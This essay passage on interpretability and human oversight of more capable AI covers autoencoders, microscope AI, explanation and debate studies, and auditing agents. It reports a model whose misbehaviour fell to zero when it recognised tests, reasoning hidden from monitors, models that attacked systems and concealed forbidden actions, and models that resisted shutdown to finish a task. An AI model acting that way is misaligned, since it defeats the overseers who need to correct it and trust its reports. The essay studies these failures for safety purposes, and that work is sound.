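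Google DeepMind's interpretability team became less hopeful about the same tool, sparse autoencoders, after spending much of 2024 on them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the autoencoders' approximation errors showed no sign of going away. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false. Autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, which microscope AI requires, but the team no longer expected to reverse-engineer a whole network.

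Neel Nanda, who runs the team, discussed this change with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2025. Nanda had once thought interpretability had a low chance of enormous success, and now thought it had a high chance of medium success. The hope is to detect perhaps 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Wiblin pointed out that deception could be in the part nobody understands. Nanda answered that no other method will provide a guarantee either, so developers should combine several imperfect ones.

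Partial understanding can also mislead. Nanda gives the example of a method for editing facts in a language model, which seemed to replace the Eiffel Tower's location with Rome. The edited model even gave directions to the tower that included a train to Rome. But the edit had apparently drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. When a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome".

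Google DeepMind describes a case where partial understanding was enough. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had little idea how the rest of the model worked, but unlike engineers who have never heard of the levee pattern, they knew which concept to look for.

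Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction, as Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full understanding has proved difficult to reach, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, though the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work has also become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so supervisors who read only what a model writes will miss more of its thinking.

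Some researchers still hope to understand models almost completely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early on reading neurons directly. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the vision network InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable, but Cammarata found that at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in size or training data. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron responses had one main function, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

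Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis holds, researchers could study networks without first training an autoencoder to untangle them. But engineers could know the job of every neuron and still miss the levee pattern, which would probably lie in how the neurons for clay, age and rainfall combine.

### Do explanations improve people's judgement?

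No published experiment has given people a manual of the kind imitative generalisation would produce and measured how well they judge a stronger model. The closest studies give people explanations or arguments written by a language model and measure how often those people accept right and wrong answers.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Each of four other groups of 25 also saw one kind of explanation, which was either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it,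 an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The table gives acceptance rates calculated from the published figures.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
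| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Showing people an argument for an answer made them more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance rose by 14 points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, so Palod and colleagues seem too harsh in calling such explanations persuasive but not informative. Their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%.

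Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If approving a bad levee does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one, 5 extra points of wrong approvals outweigh 14 extra points of right ones. Arguments for and against gave a better result, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so a difference of six or seven points in correct verdicts between two groups could easily be due to chance.

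In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then switch. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 34% of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right. Text explanations worked best for participants with experience of AI, but these participants still gave up a correct answer 36.9% of the time.

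At the overall rates, people gain from the advice as long as the AI is right in more than about 41% of disagreements. If it is right in 50 of 100 disagreements, they correct 24 mistakes and make 17 new ones. An honest model that knows more than its supervisors would easily exceed 41%. The danger is a model that is right about most things but wrong, deliberately or not, about the few that matter, because people will have learned to switch to its answers.

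As models improve, people find it harder to add anything to their answers. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two attempts to build on that result in several fields where participants were unlikely to know anything the model did not. For the second, the researchers recruited more committed participants, let them check facts freely on the internet, and compared plain advice with a more structured form of help. Neither study found an overall advantage for groups that received extra help. The paper concludes that helping human judges is not trivial, at least when the model is already highly accurate.

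Debate gives more encouraging results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few members of the public know well, such as mirror life. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed, which could lead them to think that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true claim and the other for a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words.

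Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser who argued for one of the claims, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several judges' votes, with some weighted more heavily, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The debate group started about ten points lower than the advice group and so had more room to improve, which makes the comparison between them less clear. The 57.6% accuracy after debate is also modest, since guessing between the two claims would be right half the time.

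Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to other questions, which is closer to a manual's purpose. After a debate on one claim, some judges answered a different question about the same subject, and their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers present this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the change was not statistically significant.

People's starting beliefs also mattered in an earlier study. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims. With debate, these judges were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges with matching personas reached 78.5%, which might suggest replacing the people, but an AI judge may start well ahead of people and still gain nothing from debate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's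 accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

These experiments mainly test whether people can resist a bad argument, and only partly whether knowledge helps them. The explanations came from the models that participants were judging, or from other models arguing a case, and nothing ensured that they reflected what any model had learned. The fit term in imitative generalisation might remove many of the persuasive falsehoods that misled participants. It would not help people who apply a true manual badly, and on the exam problems even the best-informed groups were right only 60% of the time.

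### Who would wait for the engineers?

Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he mostly agreed with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern argues that a tool that only informs people has to wait for them to read, decide and act, so a system that acts directly will be faster and cheaper. He also argues that agents should become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to spend its computing time will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it.

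Segerie uses the second part against microscope AI. Human scientists discover things by trying them, and a network that is only allowed to learn from existing records cannot do that. The engineers could partly make up for this by running the experiments themselves, but then the research would go at their pace.

Olah answered that people don't have to build agents. He thought agents seemed inevitable partly because people who thought about advanced AI saw them as the shortest path. If interpretability tools became very good and the leading group of developers had a long lead over the next, that group might be able to keep to microscope AI for quite some time.

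In his overview of 11 proposals, Hubinger gives a reply to the speed objection that does not depend on such a lead. A person cannot approve every movement of a self-driving car, but if most of an advanced system's value lies in a few large decisions, a human can stay involved in those. The infrastructure bill is a good example. It takes years to pass, so a month spent studying a network would add little to the delay.

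In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by the news site Infobae, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed work instead of writing it line by line. If an engineer had contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, the same engineer would now be responsible for over 4,500. Reading them all in an eight-hour day would mean reading more than nine lines a minute, with no time to study the model that wrote them.

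Hubinger could reply that most lines of code are not high-value decisions. Choosing what to research is a better test. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. But the share rose quickly, and decisions in this field affect how later models turn out. A human who approves the final choice may be relying on hundreds of smaller choices that agents have already made.

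Keeping a person in the loop therefore looks practical when decisions are rare and already slow for other reasons, but much less so when competitors act every day. A company that spent a month studying a network before each experiment would fall behind one that let agents run the experiments, unless the study prevented serious failures that its rival suffered.

### Mathematicians catching up

In mathematics, people take in new results slowly even when nobody doubts they are correct. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move points using only addition and multiplication. It held that if such a map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

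In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, published that month, Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. A mathematician can check it by working out the stretching factor and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. Understanding why such a map exists, or how anyone could have thought of it, takes longer, but mathematicians can accept the result before they understand it. There is no similarly quick way to check the levee.

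Even people who put their names to a piece of work may not understand it well. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because, according to its programme committee, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. The two previous conferences had drawn about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. That month, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that some theorists also wanted hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them.

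The video shows the committee whether at least one person can explain the result, but it doesn't reduce the time a reader needs to learn the result. A supervisor who relied on microscope AI would also need time to learn each new concept, often without a proof or an author to explain it.

### Helping people audit agents

Even if developers use agents, what people learn from a network could help them check those agents. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists auditing first among the uses of interpretability. Before releasing a system, developers would examine what it had learned, and if they found a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they could discard the system and try again. Olah's team practised with an early auditing game. One researcher secretly altered an image classifier, for instance to label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to find the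 alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

An audit requires much less understanding of a network than microscope AI does, because auditors can start from one suspicious action and look for its cause instead of trying to learn everything the network knows. They can also work on a sample while the agents keep running. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from odd behaviour when they audited Claude Opus 4.6. Lindsey describes similar investigations of real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

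Simpler methods compete with interpretability here too. Orgad and colleagues point to a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did. Nanda told Wiblin about models that resisted being shut down in a test. His team read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish a set of mathematics problems. When the models were told in their instructions that another AI would finish the task, they stopped resisting. Reading written reasoning will work less well if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

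Some audit tools need little enough computation to run on everything a model does. One is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Having another language model read everything instead might take 100 times as much computation. Nanda reports that probes identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when users had disguised the requests well enough to get past the model's usual refusals. Developers could use probes to pick out a few cases for people to study slowly.

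Developers train a probe on examples that people have labelled. They can supply thousands of examples of harmful requests because they know what one looks like. For levees that will stand for fifteen years and then give way, engineers have no labels until somebody learns the pattern. Once they had learned it through imitative generalisation or microscope AI, they could label the old records, train a probe, and run it on every plan that an agent produced. People would have to learn the concept only once, and agents would not have to wait for them to judge each plan.
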